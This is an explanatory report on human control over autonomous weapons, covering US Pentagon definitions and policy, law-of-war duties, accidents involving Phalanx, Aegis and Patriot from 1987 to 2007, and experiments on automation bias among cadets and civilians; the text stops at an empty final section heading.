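# Human control over the use of force in autonomous weapons, with the exceptions for defensive systems and cyber tools

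## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and what human control can mean

An autonomous weapon system, as the US Department of Defense defines it, is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Navies have used such weapons for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, and some armies now field drones with similar abilities. No treaty covers the whole class, so the question of how much a person must still decide falls to the general law of war and to each country's own military policy. The United States has published its policy more fully than other countries. The core document is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials and critics alike call Directive 3000.09 and which replaced a directive of 2012. (The department, better known as the Pentagon, has also styled itself the Department of War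 since 2025.)

The definition covers only two functions, selecting a target and applying force to it. A missile that plots its own course is not autonomous in this sense if a person chose what it will hit. Gregory Allen makes this point about hypersonic missiles in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Software that improves how such a missile flies does not affect whether the Pentagon counts it as autonomous. A weapon also does not need artificial intelligence to qualify. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, treats even a landmine as a rudimentary autonomous weapon, since the victim's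 weight or presence sets it off and nobody chooses the moment or the person.

### One engagement, step by step

For example, a warship with an automatic gun may face an incoming missile. The ship's radar detects a fast object. Software compares its speed and direction with those of known threats and identifies it as a probable missile. A decision is then made to treat the object as a target, and the gun fires. The radar tracks what is left, and the crew or the software assesses whether another burst is needed.

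The ICRC (2016) distinguishes selecting a target, which includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it, from attacking it. A gun that selects targets by itself but fires only when a sailor presses a button falls outside its definition of an autonomous weapon, because a person intervenes before the attack. If the button only stops the gun from firing, the weapon is autonomous.

People can exercise control over an autonomous weapon before and after it fires, as well as at the moment of firing. Years before the weapon is used, engineers choose its target profile, the combination of shape, heat, speed or radar signature that sensor readings must match before it fires. Officials decide whether the test results are good enough. When the weapon is used, a commander sets the area in which it may fire, how long it stays active and what types of target it may engage, then switches it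 on. An operator may then approve each shot, or watch and stop the weapon if necessary. Assessing the result of a shot gives people another chance to stop the weapon, if there is time before the next one.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguishes several kinds of human control. In the ICRC's summary, a force can control the weapon's parameters, such as the types of target, control the environment in which the weapon is used, and have a person supervise it. Control of the environment is the easiest to overlook. A barrier that keeps civilians out of the area, for example, changes what the weapon can hit without changing the weapon itself.

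### Semi-autonomous, supervised, autonomous

The Pentagon defines its categories by what the operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant, once activated, to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The standard example is the "fire and forget" missile, which homes in unaided after a pilot picks out an enemy aircraft and launches.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can end the engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A ship's close-in gun usually works this way. Supervised weapons still count as autonomous, though many readers take the word to mean that nobody is watching.

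The usual example of an autonomous weapon without that supervision is the Harpy, an Israeli drone some decades old. Allen explains that in its autonomous mode, it circles over a region for up to nine hours, waiting for radio emissions that match a stored library of enemy radars, then flies into the source. It does this with conventional software, and its maker openly acknowledges that it is an autonomous weapon.

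The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on the phrase "specific target group", which the Pentagon's glossary defines as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Neither a general class of targets nor a particular model of tank qualifies. So an officer who sends out a drone with instructions to destroy any tank of a given model has launched an autonomous weapon, even though a human chose the model.

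*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article on the law and policy site Just Security, argues that writers routinely conflate "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" weapons. It adds that some of the competing phrases describe what a machine can do, while others describe what a military allows. The month before, President Trump had signed a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update its directive on autonomous weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* dates the signing to June 5.

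The article also faults the Pentagon for not making clear how tightly bounded a target group must be. This seems too harsh on the broadest cases, since the glossary already rules out an order such as "any armoured vehicle". But the article also gives a harder case, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. The glossary doesn't settle whether the drones may then search for the tanks one by one. The operator did select that formation, but it no longer exists, and the drones would have to work out which tanks had belonged to it.

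The same machine can be an autonomous or a semi-autonomous weapon, depending on the procedure its owners follow and perhaps on a software setting. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator who supervises and can intervene. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator must make the final call on each target, so in the field the Altius is a semi-autonomous weapon.

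It is hard to establish whether a weapon acted autonomously in past use. A 2021 UN report described the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, engaging retreating forces in Libya without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator performs the drone's precision strikes. Wreckage would probably not show who is right, because the answer depends on what the operators did before the data link ended.

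### In, on and out of the loop

Journalists, academics and many officers prefer shorter terms. A human "in the loop" must approve each engagement, a human "on the loop" can only stop it, and a human "out of the loop" can do neither. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches these terms to semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons respectively.

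The labels show whether a shot needs somebody's approval, but they are a misleading measure of control. The homing missile's pilot counts as "in the loop", although there may be no way to call the missile back after launch, while the sailor beside the ship's gun is only "on the loop" but can still stop the firing. The missile's classification also depends on tactics. The Pentagon counts such missiles as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximise the likelihood that only the chosen targets are within the seeker's field when it switches on. If a crew fired the same missile towards a crowded strait in the hope that it would find a warship, the seeker would be selecting the target.

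A larger omission is everything the commander decides before activation. One commander might activate a defensive gun for ten minutes over open sea, after checking that no friendly or civilian aircraft is near, while another activates a circling drone for a week over a city, with permission to strike military vehicles. If an operator with a stop button supervises each weapon, both are "on the loop". But the drone operates about a thousand times as long, and a city holds far more that might match a target profile by accident. The first commander can more or less list the objects that might trigger the gun, but the second cannot know which trucks will be on which streets days later, who will be in them, or whether the army that owned them has since abandoned them.

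The ICRC similarly argues that the risk that events will make the user's judgement out of date grows with the size of the area, the length of the operation and how fast the setting changes. One could go further and argue that the first commander would have more control without a stop button than the second has with one. That depends on how well the second can watch a whole city, which is a question about human performance that can't be settled by choosing a label.

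### What the law asks of an attacker

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, places three main duties on anyone who attacks. *Distinction* means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or at soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precautions* require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. These duties also apply to defensive fire, because the treaty definition of an attack covers violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence".

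These duties fall on people partly because some of the rules address "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a state or an armed group can act only through human beings. According to the ICRC, humans, not machines, apply the law and have to obey it. A machine can carry out technical tasks, but a person has to judge whether those tasks are enough to make the attack lawful, and answer for that judgement.

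The other reason is the kind of judgement involved. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to aim it, the ICRC points out, and a person's status can change within seconds. Objects vary in how much judgement they require. An enemy submarine is a military objective by its nature and has a signature that few merchant ships share. But a civilian truck that soldiers have borrowed is a lawful target only while they use it, and families fleeing the fighting may be driving the same model.

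The ICRC therefore holds that the user of an autonomous weapon must judge in advance that every possible strike would be lawful, over the whole area and for the whole time the weapon is active. The user must do this because they do not know what will trigger the weapon or when. This argument assumes that an attack begins at activation. The ICRC chooses that point because it is the last moment at which a person is certain to make a judgement, but it acknowledges that others disagree. It also holds that if a weapon fires too fast for anyone to intervene, the duty of precaution may require a slower one where that would be feasible and safer for civilians.

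The US government accepts that people carry these duties but is more hopeful about the machines. In a March 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it argued that automated identification, tracking and engagement can let weapons strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Both sides can be right, because they are discussing different errors. Better sensors make a weapon less likely to hit something that doesn't fit its target profile, but they do much less to stop it from hitting something that fits the profile and is not a lawful target. That second error is rare when the targets are incoming missiles, but it may be the main one when they are people.

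### The loop that US policy does not require

Pentagon policy does not require a human in the loop, and Allen quotes and corrects two senior American officers who told reporters that it did. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that policy required a human to authorise the engagement at some point. Two months later General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, described a similar rule for lethal effects against people as "well within our current policies". Allen points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy, and the 2023 revision did not add it. Pelini's mistake was odd, because supervised defence against incoming drones is among the uses that the directive makes easier to approve.

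The Pentagon requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a person must assess the setting and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. A US white paper of August 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons and even between functions of a single weapon.

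Critics find the Pentagon's standard too loose. Many states and campaigners instead want "meaningful human control", a stricter standard that has no agreed definition either. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an article on a military education site, argues that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control while the weapon is in use, so designers may have to limit weapons to speeds humans can keep up with. The Pentagon's standard allows that limit but does not require it. A gun that fires on its own over an empty sea could meet the standard, and so in principle could a weapon that nobody supervises.

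### Exempt from review, or outside the directive

The directive has two kinds of exception, which commentators often confuse. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from top Pentagon officials before development and again before fielding, a step known as senior review. Some weapons are *exempt* from this review, including supervised systems that defend ships or bases against missiles and other objects. Makers of exempt weapons must still test them realistically and design them for appropriate human judgment, and lawyers must still review them.

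An *exclusion* goes further, because no part of the directive applies. The Pentagon excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and several other categories. The ICRC therefore counts landmines as autonomous weapons while the main US policy on autonomous weapons does not cover them. Treating them separately makes some sense, since particular treaties restrict or ban them.

The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, though other rules do. Allen's commentary misleadingly describes them as "exempted", which suggests that the rest of the directive still binds them. When the revised directive came out in January 2023, Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters that several other policies govern how the department develops and uses cyber systems. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of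 autonomous weapon systems* (2023), he added that the department saw no need for a cyber requirement in this directive "at this time".

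## Automatic defences and their accidents, 1980 to 2007

The supervised defences that the Pentagon exempts from senior review are much older than its directive. The US Navy tested Phalanx, an automatic gun that shoots down missiles, aboard the USS Bigelow in 1977, and the first orders followed in 1978, according to GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, a fact sheet on a Pentagon website. By January 1984 the Navy also had Aegis, which links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, and the Army had Patriot, a missile system that protects troops and bases on land. Crews can set all three to fire without further approval or to wait for a person's approval. Some of the accidents described below depended on that setting, while in others people made the fatal mistake themselves.

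### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

Phalanx is a ship's last layer of defence, meant to destroy missiles and aircraft that have got past the ship's longer-range weapons, according to the Navy training text *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*. The gun has its own search and tracking radars, so it needs almost nothing from the rest of the ship. General Dynamics' sales brochure *Phalanx Close In Weapon System* (2024) gives a top rate of 4,500 rounds a minute and a magazine of 1,550 rounds, so the gun can fire them all in about 21 seconds.

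In automatic mode, Phalanx carries out the whole engagement by itself unless an operator overrides it. In manual mode, the computer only recommends firing, and the operator has to fire the gun. In stand-by mode, the gun engages nothing.

Aegis covers the whole ship and much more of the sky. Its radar can search, track and guide missiles at the same time and follow more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). NAVSEA, which buys and maintains the Navy's ships, puts automation that reduces dependence on operators at the core of the design. Crews shape that automation in advance through "doctrine", here meaning rules entered into the computer. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, which specifies handbooks for ship combat systems in general, explains that these rules adjust and select the system's automatic reactions to threats.

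A rule of this kind might cover any contact that approaches from a given direction, above a given speed, without a friendly identification signal. Depending on the mode, the computer then alerts an officer, proposes an engagement for approval, or launches a missile unless somebody stops it. In the most automatic mode, people exercise most of their judgement when they write the rule and decide when to switch it on.

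Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode. This description comes from *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an essay for a Washington think tank. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the system for more than 35 years.

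Hawley's main complaint is that Patriot's automatic mode gives an operator few points at which to influence what the computer does. Engineers adapted its logic from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Very little at that height could be mistaken for a warhead, and in a real attack nobody would worry much about a wasted shot. Patriot works in lower and far more crowded air, so the Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. This changed with the Gulf War of 1991, because engaging a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for an operator to direct step by step.

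### How long a ship's crew has

The case for letting such weapons fire by themselves starts with geometry. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the earth hides a missile that skims the sea until it is quite close. If both heights are in metres, the distance in kilometres at which a ship's radar can first detect the missile is roughly

4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height).

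The constant allows for the atmosphere bending radar waves slightly. With a radar 20 m above the water and a missile at 5 m, the distance is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that in about 92 seconds. A supersonic missile at 850 metres a second takes about 32 seconds.

A person gets only part of that time. Suppose the crew wants to hit the missile at least 5 km from the ship, detecting and tracking it take 10 seconds, and the interceptor averages 800 metres a second. These round figures are illustrative and do not describe any particular ship.

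| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From the radar horizon to the ship | 92 s | 32 s |
| Less the missile's last 5 km | 17 s | 6 s |
| Less detection and tracking | 10 s | 10 s |
| Less the interceptor's flight | 6 s | 6 s |
| Left for a person to decide | 59 s | 10 s |

Ten seconds is very little time to question what the screen shows, though it may be enough to approve something expected. The crew has even less time if it wants to see whether the interceptor hit and fire another if it missed, because it must then plan the first interception further out, at 10 km for example. By the same calculation, this leaves about 36 seconds against the slower missile and none against the faster one, since the interceptor would have to launch before the radar had finished tracking its target.

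There is even less time to decide whether to fire a close-in gun. A missile 1.5 km away reaches the ship in five seconds at the slower speed and in less than two at the faster. Nobody can usefully approve a shot in that time, although an officer may have had a minute or more to switch the gun to automatic.

The calculation assumes a bad case, in which the crew's first warning is the missile appearing over the horizon. A higher radar or a surveillance aircraft gives the crew more time to respond, while several missiles at once leave less, as later wars have shown. A crew that can watch the attacking aircraft before it launches, as the USS Stark's crew could, may have many minutes.

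### The Stark, 1987

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage jet hit the U.S. frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf with two French-made, sea-skimming Exocet missiles and killed 37 of the crew. Iraq was at war with Iran, not with the United States, and its pilots had been attacking shipping in the Gulf for months. The U.S. Navy (2018) released the file of its formal inquiry, in which Rear Admiral Grant Sharp reconstructed the attack minute by minute.

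The Stark's radar picked up the jet at 20:58. At 21:03, a radar operator asked permission to radio a standard warning, and the officer running the watch told him to wait. At 21:05, the jet turned towards the ship, and nobody in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew directs the ship in combat, noticed. The pilot launched an Exocet at 21:07 and another about a minute later. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon, but the watch at first took it for something on the surface. The crew sent its radio warnings at 21:08. Both missiles hit at about 21:09.

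Phalanx was in stand-by throughout. Its operator had gone to the toilet at about 20:50 and was still away. No officer ordered the gun into even its manual mode or ordered any weapon to engage. The watch had assumed that the jet would fly harmlessly past, as Iraqi jets usually did. According to the *Stark Report*, an analysis in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine, one of the crew had also switched off the audible alarm for incoming missiles because, he said later, it went off too easily and distracted him.

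The weapon's computer made none of the decisions in this case. The Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* reports that the captain, Glenn Brindel, normally kept the gun in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. But even in manual the gun should have sounded an alarm, as officials explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. Sharp's finding that the gun was in stand-by probably explains why it did not.

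It is less certain that Phalanx would have saved the ship. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reports Sharp's conclusion that the ship's combat system as a whole, "if properly employed", could have defended it without the ship taking the first hit. According to a more cautious U.S. Naval Institute analysis, the gun might have stopped both missiles if it had been on automatic and the ship had turned broadside, but the missiles may have come in along the edge of the gun's blind zone. The U.S. Navy file records that a badly connected wire had been making the gun fail one of its tests intermittently, and that the crew had not fired it since 22 March.

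The Stark, the usual example of too little automation, shows that an automatic weapon can't protect a crew that leaves it off, but the crew also had enough time to defend the ship by hand. Three days earlier, when an Iraqi Mirage approached the destroyer USS Coontz, the destroyer's crew challenged the jet by radio at 39 miles, turned the ship so that its weapons could bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys, none of which required an automatic mode.

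### Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

Fourteen months later, on 3 July 1988, an American crew in the same waters made the opposite mistake. The Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The cruiser was in a gunfight with Iranian boats at the time. The airliner had just taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, and its route took it towards the ship. The crew identified it as a probable F-14 fighter and sent warnings that the pilots did not answer. The captain decided to fire a little under four minutes after hearing of a possible threat.

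Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which the Secretary of Defense approved that August. Data recorded by Aegis showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code, but members of the ship's crew had reported a military code and, in the last minutes, a descent towards the ship. Fogarty attributed the difference to stress and to unconscious distortion of the data by people who expected an attack.

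The radar and computers tracked the airliner correctly, and people identified it, judged it hostile and fired. The system's design contributed, because the large displays did not show altitude. Someone had to read the figures from a smaller screen and compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The earlier attack on the Stark probably also influenced the crew, since commanders in the Gulf had changed the rules of engagement after it and no captain wanted to be the next to take the first hit.

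Flight 655 is the strongest case against treating a human in the loop as a safeguard in itself. But an automatic mode would not necessarily have spared the airliner. It acts on the rules and labels the crew has entered, and this crew had already labelled the aircraft a presumed enemy, so a computer might have fired sooner.

### Gunfire at the wrong object, 1991 to 2007

In February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces fired Silkworm anti-ship missiles towards the battleship USS Missouri and its escorts. The Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses a missile's radar. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, the USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode, and it locked on to the chaff and fired. Several rounds hit the Missouri, though nobody died. This is the closest of all these accidents to a pure machine error, because people had put the gun on automatic, which was reasonable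 with a real missile in the air, but the computer chose the target and fired.

Human error played a larger part in the Phalanx accident of 1996. During an exercise in the Pacific that June, the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri was supposed to shoot at a target towed by an American A-6 Intruder. Phalanx instead tracked the aircraft and shot it down. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had given the order to fire too early. The gun's computer could distinguish an approaching object from the sea and sky, but it could not distinguish the crewed aircraft from the target.

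The worst of the gun accidents happened on land, at the Lohatlha training area in South Africa, on 12 October 2007. During an exercise, a 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung out of its firing sector and fired a burst along a line of other guns, killing nine soldiers and wounding more than a dozen. South Africa's official inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, although early press reports suggested that the gun's software might be at fault, and writers on autonomous weapons still cite the accident as a killing by a robot. If the inquiry was right, neither a computer nor a person selected the soldiers as targets, so the accident is little evidence about target selection. The human decisions that mattered were then about how the gun was maintained and where people stood.

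All three guns were deployed to shoot at objects. This makes their users' legal obligations much simpler, as the ICRC's distinction between submarines and civilian trucks suggests, but people can still be in the line of fire. Aircraft carry crews and passengers, and there may be ships and soldiers behind a decoy.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot did its main job well during the invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so. But the batteries also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. Two of the 11 engagements by American batteries were therefore against friendly aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley,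 2007), a review of how the Army had designed Patriot around its operators, gives this rate as 18%. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

The first aircraft lost was a British Tornado, on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an "identification friend or foe" query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, but received no reply. The battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired on the aircraft.

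The computer misidentified the Tornado because its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad. Engineers had based them on the many such missiles in use around the world, rather than on those that Iraq was known to have. Even with sensors that worked perfectly, the Tornado would have fitted the target profile. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

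People and equipment had also failed in other ways. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and a poor picture of the air traffic. Nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler identification mode that all coalition aircraft used.

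A person decided to launch, but the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, without focusing on how to recognise false alarms. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That finding clears the crew more than the rules themselves, which the British inquiry listed among the causes because they were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

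After the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers in stand-by. Early in April, radar interference produced a false track that the computer classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire, meaning only to prepare, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker as it neared the missile's expected position, detected a US Navy F/A-18 there and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

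In this case, the computer classified the false track and launched, but a person had unknowingly given the order that removed the last barrier. He either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. The safeguard had added a human step, but it also meant that a routine order could now allow a launch.

Investigators and Hawley disagreed about the blame. Ricks (2004) reported in the Washington Post article *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that a military investigation attributed the shooting to operators at two Patriot batteries. An Army board also recommended reprimanding the fire director for not aborting the missile after launch, a criticism Hawley calls hindsight. The criticism has some force because the abort option existed, but a crew that believed a ballistic missile was coming had little reason to abort.

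### More control for the operator, and its price

The Defense Science Board found three shortfalls behind the Patriot accidents. The main electronic identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war. Data links between air defence units were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". Crews operated Patriot largely automatically and trusted its software, an approach that suited heavy missile attacks much better than the war they were in. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

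That ratio affects what share of the system's alarms are false. If, for illustration, the system mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms over 41,000 flights. With nine real missiles over the same period, nearly a third of its alarms would be false. During a mass missile attack with few friendly aircraft in the air, the same error rate would hardly matter. So a crew can't judge how far to trust the computer from its accuracy alone, because that also depends on what else is flying.

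The board recommended more operator oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to support it. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing that year had already gone further, recommending that crews operate Patriot manually and avoid "autonomous fire units". The phrase seems to mean batteries working without a proper link to headquarters, like the one that shot down the Tornado, not weapons that select their own targets.

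Putting a person back in charge helps only if that person can tell when the computer is wrong. Hawley found in his 2007 review that tests before the war had shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft, but that developers had not fully corrected the problem and the Army had not covered it in training. Crews practised set drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's own board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

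Human control can also be too tight. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from its own controllers. Hawley argues that this put Patriot out of action, because a ballistic missile often arrives before such approval could. No more Iraqi missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the restriction would have done. He also accepts that defending against a saturation attack requires a high level of automation, and warns that operators who trust the computer too little can be overwhelmed.

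The Army changed its training after 2003. Trainees now practise incidents like those in Iraq and learn how to check the computer's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that courses had not become much longer and that crews still moved on before they were truly proficient. In tests of later software, operators still made the same kinds of mistake, particularly in unscripted situations they had not been trained for.

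## Tests of whether a supervising human catches the machine's errors, 2004 to 2026

A supervisor who can stop an automatic weapon may still let it fire at the wrong object because they trust it too much or are not paying attention. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, especially by accepting its advice when it is wrong. *Vigilance loss* is the tendency to miss a rare event after hours of watching nothing happen.

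A supervisor who can only veto is vulnerable to both inattention and misplaced trust in the computer, because silence counts as agreement. To prevent a wrong shot, the supervisor must notice the engagement, doubt the computer's classification and act in time. If, for illustration, those steps succeeded 90%, 70% and 80% of the time, the supervisor would stop only about half of the wrong shots. If the weapon needs consent to fire, an inattentive operator can't cause a wrong shot, though they can let a real missile through. An operator who trusts a wrong classification can still cause one, as when a Patriot crew fired on a British Tornado in 2003.

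### Cadets and civilians at the same task

The most direct test on military people took place in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets to sort pictures of aircraft into friendly and enemy by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each cadet did ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and some features hidden. The cadet gave an answer, usually received a recommendation said to come from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

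They compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. The civilians had done the same task in an earlier survey, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). The researchers measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's advice against a visual guide. When the advice was wrong, cadets switched to it in an estimated 8.3% of rounds and civilians in 18.2%. The article's lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right.

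The article's figure for how often cadets rejected correct advice, about 45% of rounds in both groups, is probably misleading. It would mean that cadets distrust good machines far more than they trust bad ones. But only about half the advice was correct, so they would have had to reject nearly nine-tenths of it. The count seems to include people who already had the right answer and so had no reason to switch. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice in total, and the article's count is 516. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

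The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right. Civilians got 52%, hardly better than guessing between two answers, and those who were guessing had good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores, sex, age and knowledge of AI, but the civilians had also taken the survey three years earlier. Kahn and colleagues think military education helped but say they can't prove it.

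Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy. In a real unit, the same behaviour would make crews dependent on what the army tells them about a weapon, and Patriot crews in 2003 had learned to trust their system.

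The experiment reproduces the time pressure of a real engagement fairly well, but the cadets were not tired or in danger, and they did not have to keep watch for hours. The experiment also could not test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no alert, because every opportunity to reconsider came with a recommendation.

### A little knowledge of AI

The earlier survey was much larger, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn studied how reliance on AI changes with a person's background in it, which they measured by knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimated that people with the least background switched after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They argue that a little knowledge makes people overrate their understanding,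 while more knowledge makes them aware of what can go wrong.

If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course on AI could make operators rely on it more. But the survey is weak evidence for this. Few people were near the top of the scale, and only 25 of some 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. Switching was also not always a mistake, since half the advice was right. The average participant got only 53% of the practice rounds right, so many of those who deferred to the AI had little skill at the task themselves.

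### Random advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reported far more deference in a simulated drone mission, run first with 135 participants from a university and then with 423 people online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds apiece, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to launch a missile.

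The robot's opinions were random, and it disagreed with the participant half the time. When it disagreed in the first experiment, participants reversed their answers 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy in those trials fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In the second experiment, they reversed their answers 67.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. They reversed their answers this often even though the robot had introduced itself as fallible and the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

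The robot's appearance hardly mattered. Participants reversed about 68% of their answers when a humanlike robot disagreed with them, and 65% when a plain machine disagreed in a text box. This makes the result more relevant to weapons, whose computers usually show symbols on a screen.

The cadets' rate is not directly comparable, because wrong advice sometimes agreed with a wrong first answer. If they began with the right answer about as often as they had in practice, they accepted roughly one in nine of the wrong recommendations that contradicted their first answer. The most likely reason for the gap is that the cadets could look at the wing again and compare it with the guide. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Deferring to the robot was reasonable given that belief, but the belief was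 mistaken, and nobody gave them feedback that could have corrected it.

Holbrook and colleagues caution that their task does not resemble real military targeting and that future studies should include soldiers and police. But an air defence operator may be in much the same position as their participants, because the symbol on the screen comes from the same computer the operator is supposed to check. The crew that shot down the Tornado had little other information.

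People may defer less to machines on moral questions. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in military ethical decisions, reports that many participants who got advice from a robot doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong. None mentioned following it blindly. However, these are self-reports, and a radar operator faces a question of fact, on which a computer seems much more of an authority than on a moral one.

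### Twenty-four hours at the console

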